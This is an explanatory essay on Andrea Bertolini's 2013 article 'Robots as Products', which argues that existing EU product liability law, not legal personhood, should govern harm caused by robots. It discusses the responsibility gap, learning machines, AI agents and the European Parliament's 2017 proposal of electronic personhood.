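# Bertolini's "Robots as Products": product liability instead of legal personhood for robots

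## Who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm

Andrea Bertolini's *Robots as Products* (2013) is a law article about who should pay when a robot injures someone or damages their property. Bertolini, an Italian private lawyer, argued that robots are products, and that neither their autonomy nor their ability to learn is a reason to make them legal persons or replace the existing liability rules. In his view, lawmakers may still have good policy reasons to write special rules for a particular kind of robot, but the technology alone does not justify them.

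Bertolini wrote the article as a postdoctoral fellow at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, within RoboLaw, a research project on how the law should deal with robotics. Erica Palmerini, also at Sant'Anna, coordinated the project, which started in March 2012 with just under €1.5 million from the EU, according to RoboLaw's *Project Description*. The project responded to a complaint from laboratories and manufacturers that they could not judge their own legal risks until somebody had worked out how the law applied to them, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results. Bertolini and Palmerini (2014) wrote *Regulating Robotics* at the request of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, and in September 2014 the RoboLaw researchers presented their guidelines for lawmakers at the Parliament (Robohub, 2014).

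### Fault, strict and product liability

Suppose a robotic lawnmower rolls out of its owner's garden and cuts the foot of a woman walking past. She has medical bills and loses a month's wages. Liability law determines whether she bears those costs, and it can shift them to someone else on several grounds.

One approach is fault liability, the duty to pay for harm caused by one's own careless or intentional conduct. If the manual told the owner to keep the gate shut and he left it open, the woman has a good claim against him. If he took all the care anyone could ask of him, she has no claim, however bad the wound. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, point out that besides compensating victims, fault rules give people a reason to be careful beforehand and punish those who were not.

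Strict liability is the duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. Legal systems often apply it to people who keep animals and to employers whose staff injure someone in the course of their work. If the law treated mower owners in the same way, the woman would need to show only that the mower had cut her, and the owner would be liable even if the gate had been shut. The usual justification is that a person who enjoys the benefits of a risky thing should also bear its costs. Economists of law also argue that whoever can best reduce the risk or insure against it should pay. Bertolini and Episcopo observe that the stricter the rule, the more it serves to compensate victims and the less it serves to deter or punish.

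Product liability is the producer's duty to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. If the mower's blade should have stopped when the machine left the lawn but didn't, the woman can claim from the manufacturer without showing that any engineer was careless. She must still show a defect, which makes product liability less strict than its reputation suggests. If the mower had every safeguard that people could expect, she has no claim against its maker, even though it cut her. Bertolini thought that most American courts, and to some extent European ones, come close to asking whether the producer took proper care when they decide how safe a product should have been.

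Whichever ground the woman chooses, she will be suing a human being or a company. According to CORDIS, RoboLaw's survey of existing law found that a robot cannot itself be liable, but its maker, owner or user can be. The survey also found that, in practice, victims struggle to link the damage to anyone's conduct when nobody clearly controls the robot, and when self-learning software, sensors and the surroundings may all have played a part.

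### The 1985 Directive

In 2013, the EU's product liability law was *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (the 1985 Directive), which every member state had to write into its national law. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) replaces it for products marketed after 9 December 2026.

Article 1 makes the producer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. It does not mention fault because, according to the preamble, the Council considered liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern production. Article 3 defines the producer broadly to include component makers, firms that sell the product under their own brand, and importers into the Community, so a victim need not pursue a manufacturer outside the Community. If nobody can identify the producer, the supplier is treated as the producer unless it promptly names the producer or its own supplier.

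Under Article 4, the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The woman with the injured foot can easily prove the damage. Proving the defect may require an engineer to take the mower apart, and to prove causation she has to show that the blade's failure to stop led to the wound. The owner's open gate does not help the manufacturer much, because under Article 8 a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the producer's liability to the victim. That liability can be reduced if the victim was herself at fault.

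Liability then depends on what counts as a defect. Article 6 calls a product defective when it lacks "the safety which a person is entitled to expect", taking all circumstances into account. These include how the producer presented the product, what uses one could reasonably expect, and when the product went into circulation, which roughly means when the producer released it for sale. A mower sold in 2010 therefore has to meet the expectations of 2010, and a safer model in 2013 does not make it defective. The preamble ties the test to what the public at large may expect, so an individual buyer's expectations don't decide it.

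Even when the victim has proved all this, the producer can escape liability by proving one of several defences in Article 7. One of the two that matter most to Bertolini's argument is Article 7(d), which excludes liability when the defect is due to compliance with mandatory public regulations. Bertolini read this narrowly: a manufacturer must show that the feature the rules required caused the damage, and it is not enough that its mower met the technical standards in general.

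Under the development risk defence in Article 7(e), a producer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, could not have revealed the defect. An example would be a mower battery that gives off a vapour no scientist yet had reason to think harmful. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced accessible at the time, not just what was customary in the producer's industry, which makes the defence harder to use. Article 15 also lets a member state abolish the defence.

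The 1985 Directive limits what a victim can recover. Article 9 covers death, personal injury, and damage to property other than the defective product. The property must be of a kind meant for private use, and the victim must mainly have used it that way. A threshold of 500 ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro) excludes small property claims. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. A producer's liability normally has no ceiling, but Article 16 allows a member state to cap the total for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU.

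### What it takes to be a legal person

The woman cannot sue the mower, because the mower is not a legal person. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights, duties and property. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. A company can own a building, sign a contract, take on debts and defend itself in court, and its shareholders do not normally have to pay its debts.

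Legal personhood doesn't depend on intelligence. A newborn baby can own a house, though an adult must act for it to sell one, and a company is a legal person without having a mind. The question of whether a robot should be a legal person therefore has two different kinds of answer, and Bertolini and Episcopo argue that much of the debate goes wrong by mixing them.

The ontological reason for recognising an entity as a legal person is the kind of thing it is. Modern law recognises every human being from birth, whether or not doing so is convenient, and someone who thinks a robot could be conscious or free might say it deserves the same. The functional reason is that the status is useful. Legislators gave companies personhood because it makes business easier to organise, in particular by keeping a firm's assets and debts separate from its owners'.

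The consequences of making a robot a legal person depend on the lawmaker's reason for doing so. If a robot were a legal person because of its nature, it would not only be liable for accidents but also have a claim to rights that protect its own interests. A legislature could instead make a trading program a legal person so that creditors had a registered fund to claim against, which would not imply anything about how people should treat the program. Bertolini had already made this distinction in 2013. He found no ontological reason to recognise any existing robot as a legal person, but he left open the possibility of doing so for functional reasons.

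### The responsibility gap

Bertolini set out to answer a challenge from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines do some things for which no human can justly be held responsible.

The argument starts from the principle that it is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle because the manufacturer specifies how they will behave, usually in a manual, and so enables the user to control them. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. The manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, since no user could have planned for that.

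Matthias argues that the maker of a learning machine no longer has enough control to pass on, and that successive techniques have weakened this control. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can inspect or correct any of them. An artificial neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, stores what it has learned across a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so the maker can only feed in test cases and observe the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, weakens control further. The system has to make mistakes to improve, and it may go on learning in use, so its behaviour can change after testing. In genetic programming, the maker does not even write the code, because a simulated process of mutation and selection produces it.

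Matthias's best-known case is a lift in an office tower that adapts to the movements of the people in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great financial cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings since installation, so nobody at the firm could have predicted or prevented the delay. The case is an awkward test of product liability because Article 9 of the 1985 Directive does not cover purely financial loss. His case of an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO fits better. The dog learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat, and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody should answer for this.

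Matthias did not think human supervision would solve the problem, because people cannot usefully supervise a machine that reacts faster than they do or has information they lack. A program that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no senior pathologist is useful because no expert is available, but this also means no expert can check it. He also thought that simpler programs could not do the same work and that society would not accept going without such machines. Even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, he held that somebody must still answer for the error that did occur. He conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warning of its dangers. This is a sizeable concession, because inadequate warnings can make a product defective under Article 6.

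The argument is harder to dismiss when put in the terms of the 1985 Directive. Article 7(b) frees a producer from liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation, and AIBO's maker could try to argue this about a habit the robot picked up in its owner's home. It could also plead the development risk defence. If either defence succeeded and the parents had been careful, the child would have no one to claim from unless national law made somebody strictly liable. Matthias accepted that society already pays for some accidents that are nobody's fault, through taxes and insurance, but he worried that learning machines would make such accidents much more common.

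The 2004 article ends by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation, without choosing a remedy. Matthias went further in his 2008 book *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* ("Automata as Holders of Rights"), subtitled "a plea for a change in the law". Others drew an analogy with companies. Bertolini cites a 2012 proposal by Christophe Leroux and colleagues for an EU policy paper on robotics, which discussed giving robots legal personhood so that they could be liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status. Critics have mostly attacked the idea that a machine could be responsible. *Philosophical reflections on AI responsibility*, a working paper from the German research institute bidt, objects that AI systems will lack the necessary reason and freedom for the foreseeable future. Bertolini agreed that existing robots lack them, but he also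 disputed Matthias's first premise, that the law needs this kind of control before it can make a producer pay.

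## Bertolini's argument that robots are products

Bertolini argues that nothing about existing robots makes them more than objects, and that the law can already make someone pay for harm that objects cause. Most of his article examines the features of robots that other writers had cited as reasons for new rules.

### "Robot" is not a legal category

Bertolini begins with the difficulty of defining "robot". Merriam-Webster's first definition is a machine that looks like a human being, which excludes most industrial robots and all robotic vacuum cleaners. The Oxford English Dictionary's entry includes web crawlers and, in South Africa, traffic lights. Defining a robot as a machine that performs a task autonomously doesn't help much either, because people directly control some robots. Bertolini traces the difficulty to the word's origin in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, where it meant enslaved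 labour. The word has never had a technical meaning in engineering or law.

Bertolini prefers to classify machines by their physical form, level of autonomy, function, surroundings and interaction with people. A surgical robot and a robotic lawnmower differ on nearly all of these, so he sees no use in one body of law for both. He thinks lawmakers should take one class of application at a time and identify which of its features make the existing rules fail. His working definition of a robot, which he offers only as a description, includes pure software. The 1985 Directive defines a product as a movable thing or electricity and does not mention software, whereas the 2024 Directive lists it expressly.

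### Strong autonomy

Calling a robot autonomous may mean that it has free will, that it works without supervision, or that it learns. Bertolini treats these meanings separately because none implies the others. He also points out that an autonomous machine can be entirely predictable, and that a machine under constant human control can act unexpectedly.

Bertolini uses "strong autonomy" to mean self-awareness and free will, the capacity to set one's own ends. He accepts that a machine with this capacity would have to be a subject of law. Liability rules would need little change, because the machine could own property from which to pay its victims, and it would fear punishment because it valued its own existence and freedom. He thinks no existing robot is close to having strong autonomy. He suggests testing for it by asking whether a machine can develop rational explanations for its actions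 and so show intention. This test no longer works well, because chatbots now produce plausible reasons for their outputs on request, which does not show that they have free will.

Bertolini also thinks that nobody should build such a machine. He reports an argument by Mathias Gutman, Benjamin Rathgeber and Tareq Syed that an artificial moral agent is a contradiction in terms, because its existence and purpose always trace back to a human decision. He is wise not to rely on this argument, because children are no less free when their parents decided to have them. He argues instead that a free machine with greater powers than ours might form a conception of the good that conflicts with human interests, and people could not then stop it from dominating them. A machine programmed so that it could never harm anyone would not be free, and would still be a tool.

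Bertolini's claim about constrained machines is hasty. Someone who is psychologically incapable of killing can still choose a career, and a machine with one firm prohibition might still set many of its own ends. But this does not affect his conclusion about liability, which concerns machines that have no free will.

### Weak autonomy and the comparison with animals

Weak autonomy is the ability to operate without supervision towards ends that a human has set. Driverless cars, drones and robotic vacuum cleaners all have it to different degrees. Bertolini compares it with the legal relationship between an agent and a principal, the person for whom the agent acts. An agent who buys goods for a merchant may choose the seller and negotiate the price, yet the contract binds the merchant. A robot isn't legally an agent, but the comparison shows that actions can still be attributed to the person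 who chose the end, even when the one acting has wide discretion over the means.

Bertolini rejects some scholars' comparison of robots to domestic animals, which would make a robot's owner liable as the keeper of a dog is. Legal systems impose this liability because animals are unpredictable and cannot pay for the damage they do. Bertolini argues that a robot can work unsupervised without being unpredictable. When a dog on a walk chases a cat and trips its owner, it is following instinct against its training. When a driverless car crashes, it has either misinterpreted the data or taken an action that its program allowed and that turned out badly. Its maker can list the many things it may do.

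Bertolini concludes that a manufacturer should not make a car fully autonomous if it cannot make the car safe enough. At a minimum, a robot should be as safe as the non-robotic technology that does the same job.

Owners can still be held liable even if the comparison with animals is rejected. A careless owner may be liable for his own fault, and a legislature might also make car owners liable without fault because they are well placed to insure. Bertolini argues that the reason for such a rule would be policy, not the machine's autonomy. He also says "different considerations" should apply to a robot that modifies itself to perform tasks other than those its maker conceived it for, an exception that matters more now than it did in 2013.

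### Learning before and after sale

Bertolini first sets aside machines that only seem to learn. A robot cook that downloads a recipe is running new software, and if the software malfunctions, the victim can claim against the programmer or the maker of the hardware.

Bertolini accepts that neural networks and evolutionary methods are different, but thinks that the loss of control Matthias described mostly occurs during development. A producer should finish training a robot before selling it, just as a trainer finishes training a guide dog before a blind person relies on it. Evolutionary methods mostly run in laboratories, often in simulation, and stop once they have produced a design that works, so the machine the customer receives does not keep evolving.

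This is a poor answer to Matthias's main case. A lift that uses reinforcement learning keeps learning in use, so the producer cannot complete its training beforehand. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the lifts should learn to wait there, and when it ends they should learn to stop doing so. They will make mistakes as they learn, and more testing at the factory cannot prevent every mistake.

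Bertolini's better argument applies whenever the learning happens. A machine keeps learning after sale because its producer gave it that capacity, and the producer should allow this only with enough built-in protection against harm. He applies this to Matthias's example of a Mars rover that falls into a hole. The rover remembers which kinds of ground are hard to cross. Bertolini says that assessing unfamiliar ground is the rover's job, and that its makers would have tested it extensively on samples and imitations of such ground.

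EU lawmakers later took a similar view. According to recital 32 in the Council of the European Union's text of the 2024 Directive, a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should still have to pay for any harm that results. (The new rules cover products marketed after 8 December 2026, corrected from 9 December in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026).) In moral philosophy, a paper in the publication list of MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, similarly proposes closing the responsibility gap by holding people responsible if they voluntarily did what made a situation uncontrollable and expected to benefit from it.

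### Liability without direct control

Matthias assumed that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. Bertolini replies that private law often does this. Employers pay for harm that their staff cause at work, although an adult employee has more autonomy than any robot of 2013. Some lawyers attribute this liability to the employer's poor choice of staff, but Bertolini thinks that this fault is often a fiction, because an employer that did everything required of it still has to pay. Parents can also be liable for what their children do. In 1976 Italy's Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court, held that a father did not escape liability just because he was away on holiday.

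These people have only indirect control, through training, equipment or upbringing. Legal economists would also ask who can insure most cheaply and who can keep down the cost of settling claims. Bertolini writes that liability in private law is "merely the shifting of a cost from one side to another", and it does not always depend on moral blame.

This is his most effective reply to Matthias, because it shows that a producer may have to pay even if nobody could fairly blame it. But his examples fit the user of a robot better than its manufacturer. An employer directs the work and profits from it, as does a haulage firm that uses driverless lorries. Bertolini's later proposals focus less on the producer as such. Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, recommended strict liability for whoever can best control and manage the risk, and Bertolini (2025), in a new study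 with the same title, recommended it for a single operator of each high-risk system.

Employers' liability also differs from product liability in that an employer normally pays only when the employee has done something wrong, and a machine cannot do wrong in that sense. Under product liability, the producer must instead pay when a defect in the product caused the accident.

### Foreseeable risks and the stranded executive

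Bertolini's account of defects depends on distinguishing unpredictable behaviour from unforeseeable risk. Engineers know that pedestrians sometimes step out in front of cars, even though they can't predict when one will step out in front of a particular driverless car. For product liability, he says, a risk is unforeseeable only if existing knowledge gives no reason even to suspect it, or if it arises from an extremely remote use of the product. By this standard, most of the mistakes a learning machine might make are foreseeable.

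Bertolini applies this to Matthias's example of an adaptive lift that made an executive miss his meeting. He considers the producer liable for two reasons. The producer could have foreseen that traffic in a large building would vary, so it should have designed the lift to recognise unusual periods and not base its decisions entirely on them. It should also have foreseen emergencies and fitted an override, so that someone could quickly call the lift regardless of what it had learned.

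Bertolini acknowledges that a producer is not liable just because a risk was foreseeable. In American law, from which he takes much of this analysis, the victim of a bad design must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Courts often use a test named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a design is defective if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

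Bertolini gives no figures, so the following ones are illustrative. Suppose an override costs €3,000 over the life of a lift and cuts the chance of a costly stranding over that period from 2.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If such a stranding costs €200,000, the override saves an expected 0.02 × €200,000 = €4,000. That is more than it costs, so the design without it is defective. If the chance without the override were only 1.5 per cent, the expected saving would be €2,000 and the producer could reasonably leave the override out.

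His other suggestion is that the lift should discount unusual periods, such as a conference. This has a drawback he doesn't mention, because for Matthias a conference is exactly when the lift ought to adapt. If ignoring it made 2,000 passengers wait an extra 30 seconds each day (another invented figure), they would lose almost 17 hours a day between them. This lost time belongs in B, and it could make the more cautious design the worse one.

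Even if the executive proves that the design was bad, he cannot recover damages under the 1985 Directive, because his loss is purely financial. It is also doubtful that the lift was defective. In the preamble, the Council tied defectiveness to a lack of safety and not to "fitness for use", and a lift that comes late is inconvenient but not dangerous. Bertolini notes elsewhere that a victim cannot recover damages merely because a product is unsuitable for its purpose, but he does not apply this to the lift. Matthias had seen the difficulty and remarked that there might be no legal liability in German law.

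The executive might have a claim under national law, since Article 13 preserves other claims in contract and tort. The 2024 Directive would not help him either, because under recital 24 pure economic loss alone does not create liability.

The example works better if the man on the 34th floor has a heart attack and dies because the paramedics cannot get the lift to come. Death is damage under Article 9, and the missing override is now a matter of safety. If the override would have reduced the chance of such a death by 0.2 percentage points, and a court put the loss at €2 million, the expected saving would again be €4,000 against a cost of €3,000. A European court would not have to use this formula, because Article 6 refers to the safety people are entitled to expect, but Bertolini thought many national courts reasoned similarly.

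### When special rules make sense

Bertolini's conclusion is weaker than the title of his article suggests. He says product liability rules are "not inherently inadequate" for robots but are often ineffective, both for robots and for other products. Lawmakers may therefore want different rules for some machines, and he gives three examples to show what that choice should depend on.

The case for special treatment is strongest for robotic prostheses, although they are neither autonomous nor able to learn. Wearers use them everywhere, so producers face an almost unlimited range of accidents. A failing artificial hand might break some eggs in a shopping bag, cause a serious injury in the gym, or cause a fatal crash on the road. The market is also small (Bertolini gives a figure of fewer than two million amputees in the United States), so producers have few sales over which to spread the cost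 of claims. Bertolini thought the rights of disabled people could justify a more favourable system of compensation.

A driverless car is much more autonomous, but Bertolini regards it as a fairly ordinary product with a very large market. If lawmakers want more such cars to help children, the elderly and disabled people, they could make owners buy insurance and pay victims first. Owners might then be able to recover the money from the producer if the car had malfunctioned. He would even consider exempting producers from liability if the car met official standards, provided that an independent authority set them high, defined them narrowly and updated them regularly.

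Bertolini proposes no change in the law for robotic vacuum cleaners, even though they are autonomous, because existing law can treat them like any other household appliance.

The three examples support Bertolini's main claim well, because the case for a special rule depends on who uses the machine, how large the market is and how much society wants the machine, and does not grow with the machine's autonomy. The possible remedies include caps on damages, compensation funds that pay without proof of fault or defect, exemptions and, in some cases, legal personhood.

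### Choosing a risk and selling a defective product

The argument about learning is incomplete. The producer's choice to let its machine learn is a good reason to seek payment from the producer, but it does not prove that the machine was defective. A knife maker chooses to make knives sharp but is not liable every time someone cuts a finger. Under Article 4 of the 1985 Directive, the victim still has to prove the defect. The 2024 Directive keeps this requirement, despite the strong wording of recital 32. Under its Article 7, a court considers the ability to learn as one of the circumstances when deciding whether a product was safe enough.

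Bertolini sometimes writes as if the producer's choice were enough for liability. He says that a producer who foresees a risk, and gives the robot the dangerous capacity anyway when no safety device yet exists, should have a duty to compensate. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that the victim must prove a safer alternative, unless the alternative is a robot without that capacity. A court would then have to count the loss of everything useful about the capacity as part of the burden of the alternative design, and for many learning machines that burden would be large.

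His safety benchmark can also leave victims without compensation. A driverless car might have far fewer accidents overall than human drivers but kill a pedestrian in a situation its software handles badly. If a car only has to be as safe as an ordinary one, this car has no defect and the pedestrian's family gets nothing from the producer. Bertolini accepts that the law sometimes leaves the loss with the victim or turns to other rules. He has shown that the law can make producers pay even when a robot learns, but not that somebody will pay in every case Matthias had in mind.

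The development risk defence makes this more likely. Bertolini welcomes it as a source of flexibility, because it spares producers liability for dangers that existing scientific knowledge could not reveal. How often it would protect the maker of a learning machine depends on how specifically a court describes the defect. In Matthias's example of the robot dog that learns to gallop and injures a child, the maker surely knew that a learning robot might pick up some dangerous habit. The defence fails if the court treats that general risk as the defect, but if the defect is this particular gallop on this kind of floor, the maker may be able to prove that nobody could have discovered it. Bertolini's broad idea of foreseeability points towards the general description, but he does not say which one a court should use.

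The 2024 Directive keeps the defence, but a manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the cause was software still within its control. Recital 50 expressly mentions machine-learning algorithms. This fits Bertolini's view that learning after sale remains the producer's responsibility.

Other legal scholars doubt that the existing rules can adapt this far. Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that product liability and negligence are inadequate for AI-based robots, partly because nobody can predict or explain their behaviour, and proposes rules to supplement them. *Liability for robots II* (2022), an economic analysis, also starts from the premise that both handle robot accidents poorly. Bertolini answers the point about prediction well, since a producer can foresee a type of accident without predicting the particular one, but he says much less about explanation.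 A victim who cannot find out why a robot acted as it did will struggle to show which design would have prevented the accident, or to estimate P in the Hand formula.

### AI agents and the idea of executing a program

Throughout the article, Bertolini describes a weakly autonomous robot as one that is "executing a program". This was a fair description of a vacuum cleaner in 2013, but it is much less informative about the AI agents of 2026, systems built on large language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their developers write the training software, but the agents' behaviour comes from training and nobody writes it out in advance. A user may ask an agent in ordinary language to organise a conference or repair a website, and the agent works out the steps, writes its own code and operates other programs. The agent's computer is still executing instructions, but every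 computer does that, so the description does not help a court decide which risks the developer should have foreseen.

Bertolini can drop the phrase and keep his case against treating such agents as legal persons by nature. Bertolini and Episcopo make the same case by arguing that a machine that learns and chooses its own methods still lacks strong autonomy, because humans set its goals. His account of liability without direct control also doesn't depend on how the machine works. The developer still chose to release an agent with these abilities, and an employer can still be liable for an employee's actions without having planned each one.

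Bertolini's two categories, weak and strong autonomy, do not cover every machine. Training can produce a system that pursues an end neither its developer nor its user intended. Such a system does not fit his definition of weak autonomy, because no human set that end, but it may also lack self-awareness and free will. He could reply that only strong autonomy makes something a subject of law, so any other machine remains an object. But the machine would then be an object because it lacks awareness and freedom, not because it serves human ends.

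The bigger difficulty is deciding when an agent is defective. Bertolini's tests assume that a machine has a particular job. A driverless car raises no special problem as long as it is driving. Its maker can list what it may do on the road, and a court can compare its safety with that of an ordinary car. A general-purpose agent has no such list, and often no obvious non-robotic equivalent. A court might compare it with a human assistant when it books a flight and with conventional software when it sorts a database, and these comparisons could lead to different safety standards.

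## Electronic personhood and why the EU rejected it

A victim who cannot prove a defect, or cannot find out which of several firms caused it, may get nothing under product liability. Supporters of electronic personhood would make the robot a legal person with its own money, so that the victim could claim against it. They mostly argue on functional grounds that this status is useful, so they do not have to show that any robot is conscious or free.

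### The functional case

Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist. One company built the robot, another wrote its navigation software, and a supermarket sent it out. Each blames the others. If the robot were a legal person, the cyclist could look it up in a public register and sue it alone. The companies could then argue among themselves about who should pay.

Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo described an arrangement like this in a 2021 article. The law would require registration, public disclosure, minimum capital and possibly insurance. The firms that build and run the robot could own shares in it, receive part of its earnings and bear its liabilities in proportion. A software company with a 40 per cent share would pay €40,000 of a €100,000 claim.

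A legal person also keeps its assets separate from those of the people behind it. Bertolini's 2025 study cites Gerhard Wagner's *Robot, Inc.* (2019) on this function. In company law, the separation works in both directions. The supermarket's banks could not take the money in the robot's fund if the supermarket went bankrupt, which would protect the cyclist. But she could not take the supermarket's money if the fund ran out.

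Contracts are another reason for legal personhood. The law normally treats a purchasing program as a tool, so the firm that uses it must honour its orders. This becomes awkward when the program finds the supplier, negotiates the price and closes a deal that nobody at the firm has seen. Bertolini suggested in 2013 that registering such a program as a legal person might help. The register would show what contracts the program could make, how much it could owe and whom it represented. A seller who saw a limit of €50,000 would know not to accept an order for €80,000.

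Companies are the obvious precedent for electronic personhood, since they own property and pay damages even though no one thinks they have feelings. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI agents. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, giving an agent only those that solve a practical problem. For example, they suggest that personhood could let contracting parties sanction an agent without first settling whether it is conscious.

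Avila Negri, in *Robot as Legal Person*, is more wary of the comparison with companies, on which he thinks the pragmatic arguments mainly rely. People set up and fund a company to do business, whereas a robot has no money unless somebody decides to provide it, and this difference matters a great deal for liability.

### Who would fund the robot

Bertolini's central argument in 2013 was that before making robots legal persons, a legislature should name a specific purpose and compare other ways of achieving it. For liability, he thought personhood would mainly cap the amount that victims could recover. A person or company would still have to provide the capital, and this might well be the producer that already pays under product liability.

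A robot might instead earn its own money. If 20 cents from every delivery went into its fund, the supermarket's customers would pay for accidents through what Bertolini calls a tax on the user. He points out that a no-fault scheme, which pays victims without proof of fault or defect, could also spread the cost among users.

Suppose the cyclist's injuries cost €2 million and the robot holds €500,000. If the robot must pay whether or not it was defective, and its liability replaces the producer's, the cyclist can get only €500,000 from the robot and cannot claim the rest from the producer. Under the insurance option, the robot's owner is liable without fault and must have cover of at least €2 million.

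| Rule | Cyclist receives | Cyclist bears | Who pays her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability, defect proved | €2 million | Nothing | The producer |
| Product liability, defect not proved | Nothing | €2 million | Nobody |
| Electronic personhood | €500,000 | €1.5 million | Whoever funded the robot |
| Compulsory insurance | €2 million | Nothing | The insurer, using owners' premiums |
| Producer's liability capped at €500,000, defect proved | €500,000 | €1.5 million | The producer |

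Personhood and the cap both leave the cyclist €1.5 million short, but under personhood she can collect from the robot without proving a defect. Bertolini noted that this makes the robot's funder worse off than a producer, because the funder cannot escape liability. That is always true of claims smaller than the fund, but not always of larger ones. If the cyclist has a 20 per cent chance of proving a defect, the producer's expected liability is 0.2 × €2 million = €400,000, which is less than the €500,000 that the robot would certainly pay. If her chance is above 25 per cent, the producer's expected liability exceeds €500,000, and funding the robot is cheaper.

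The cyclist's position is the reverse. When defects are hard to prove, a certain €500,000 may be worth more to her than a small chance of €2 million. This advantage comes from not having to prove a defect. A law that made the producer pay the first €500,000 without such proof would give her the same amount, and the robot could remain a product.

Separate funds are also an expensive way to provide for rare accidents. Suppose there are 10,000 delivery robots and one accident like this each year. Putting €500,000 into every robot's fund would tie up €5 billion and still leave each victim €1.5 million short. Insurance would cover the whole loss for an average of €200 per robot each year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. If the robot's fund bought insurance instead of holding cash, the cyclist would be paid by a policy that the supermarket could have bought itself.

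Bertolini's example of a damages cap, the optional one in Article 16 of the 1985 Directive, would affect this cyclist much less. That cap can be no lower than 70 million ECU, so a producer whose victims each had injuries of €2 million would reach it no earlier than the 35th victim. A separate fund for each robot caps every victim's compensation individually, which is much harsher on someone with a serious injury.

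Low caps also give the people behind the robot less reason to prevent accidents. If each robot works for five years, its chance of having such an accident is about 0.05 per cent. Better brakes that halved this chance would prevent an average of €500 of harm per robot, but would save the robot's funder only €125. If the brakes cost €300, they would be worth fitting, but the funder would lose money on them. Suing the robot does not solve this because, as Bertolini and Episcopo argue, the threat of a sanction does not improve the behaviour of a machine that does not fear it.

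Bertolini's argument about funding does not refute the case for a single defendant, because a victim who knows whom to sue is better off even if the total amount available stays the same. But a legislature can make a company the single defendant as easily as a robot, and can require the company to insure. The firms behind the delivery robot could also set up an ordinary company to own it. That would give them much of the asset separation they wanted, although the cyclist could still sue the producer if the robot was defective.

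### What the Parliament asked for

Electronic personhood entered EU politics with the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. The resolution asked the Commission to propose legislation, since the Parliament normally cannot do so itself. It did not change the law.

The resolution's reasoning was close to the view that Bertolini had criticised four years earlier. Recital AF stated that when a robot can take autonomous decisions, traditional rules will not identify who must compensate the victim. Recital AH added that the 1985 Directive can cover only a robot's manufacturing defects. This reading was too narrow, because a dangerous design or a missing warning can also make a product defective under Article 6.

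In paragraph 59, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider six measures when assessing the impact of a future law:

- (a) compulsory insurance for particular categories of robot, as for cars;
- (b) a compensation fund, which would not only cover damage that insurance did not;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into a fund or jointly take out insurance;
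- (d) a choice between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, with either a single contribution or regular ones;
- (e) a registration number that would let anyone dealing with a robot look up its fund, the fund's contributors and any limit on liability for property damage;
- (f) in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

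Point (f) also suggested that electronic personality might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties. This would include the purchasing program. Recital AG had already said that machines pose a problem for contract law when they choose whom to deal with and negotiate terms.

The list supports Bertolini's claim that other tools can achieve the same results as personhood. Points (a) to (e) provide insurance, a fund, limited liability and a public register without requiring a robot to be a legal person. Point (f) would make the robot itself owe the compensation, but the resolution does not explain why that would help a victim who could already claim from the fund.

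Point (f) is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, in which the Parliament insisted that, except for property damage, a future law should not restrict what victims can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. The cyclist's injuries are not property damage, yet a robot with €500,000 could pay only a quarter of her claim. A law that respected paragraph 52 would have to make someone else pay the rest.

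Paragraph 56 of the Parliament's resolution states that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Mady Delvaux, the member who led the work on the resolution, said she wanted to start a discussion about liability and was not presenting electronic personhood as the best solution, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019).

### The experts' open letter

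Most of the public reaction was to point (f). In spring 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter urging the Commission not to create electronic persons. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed by mid-April. The letter had 257 signatories by 8 June, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), whose author also signed it.

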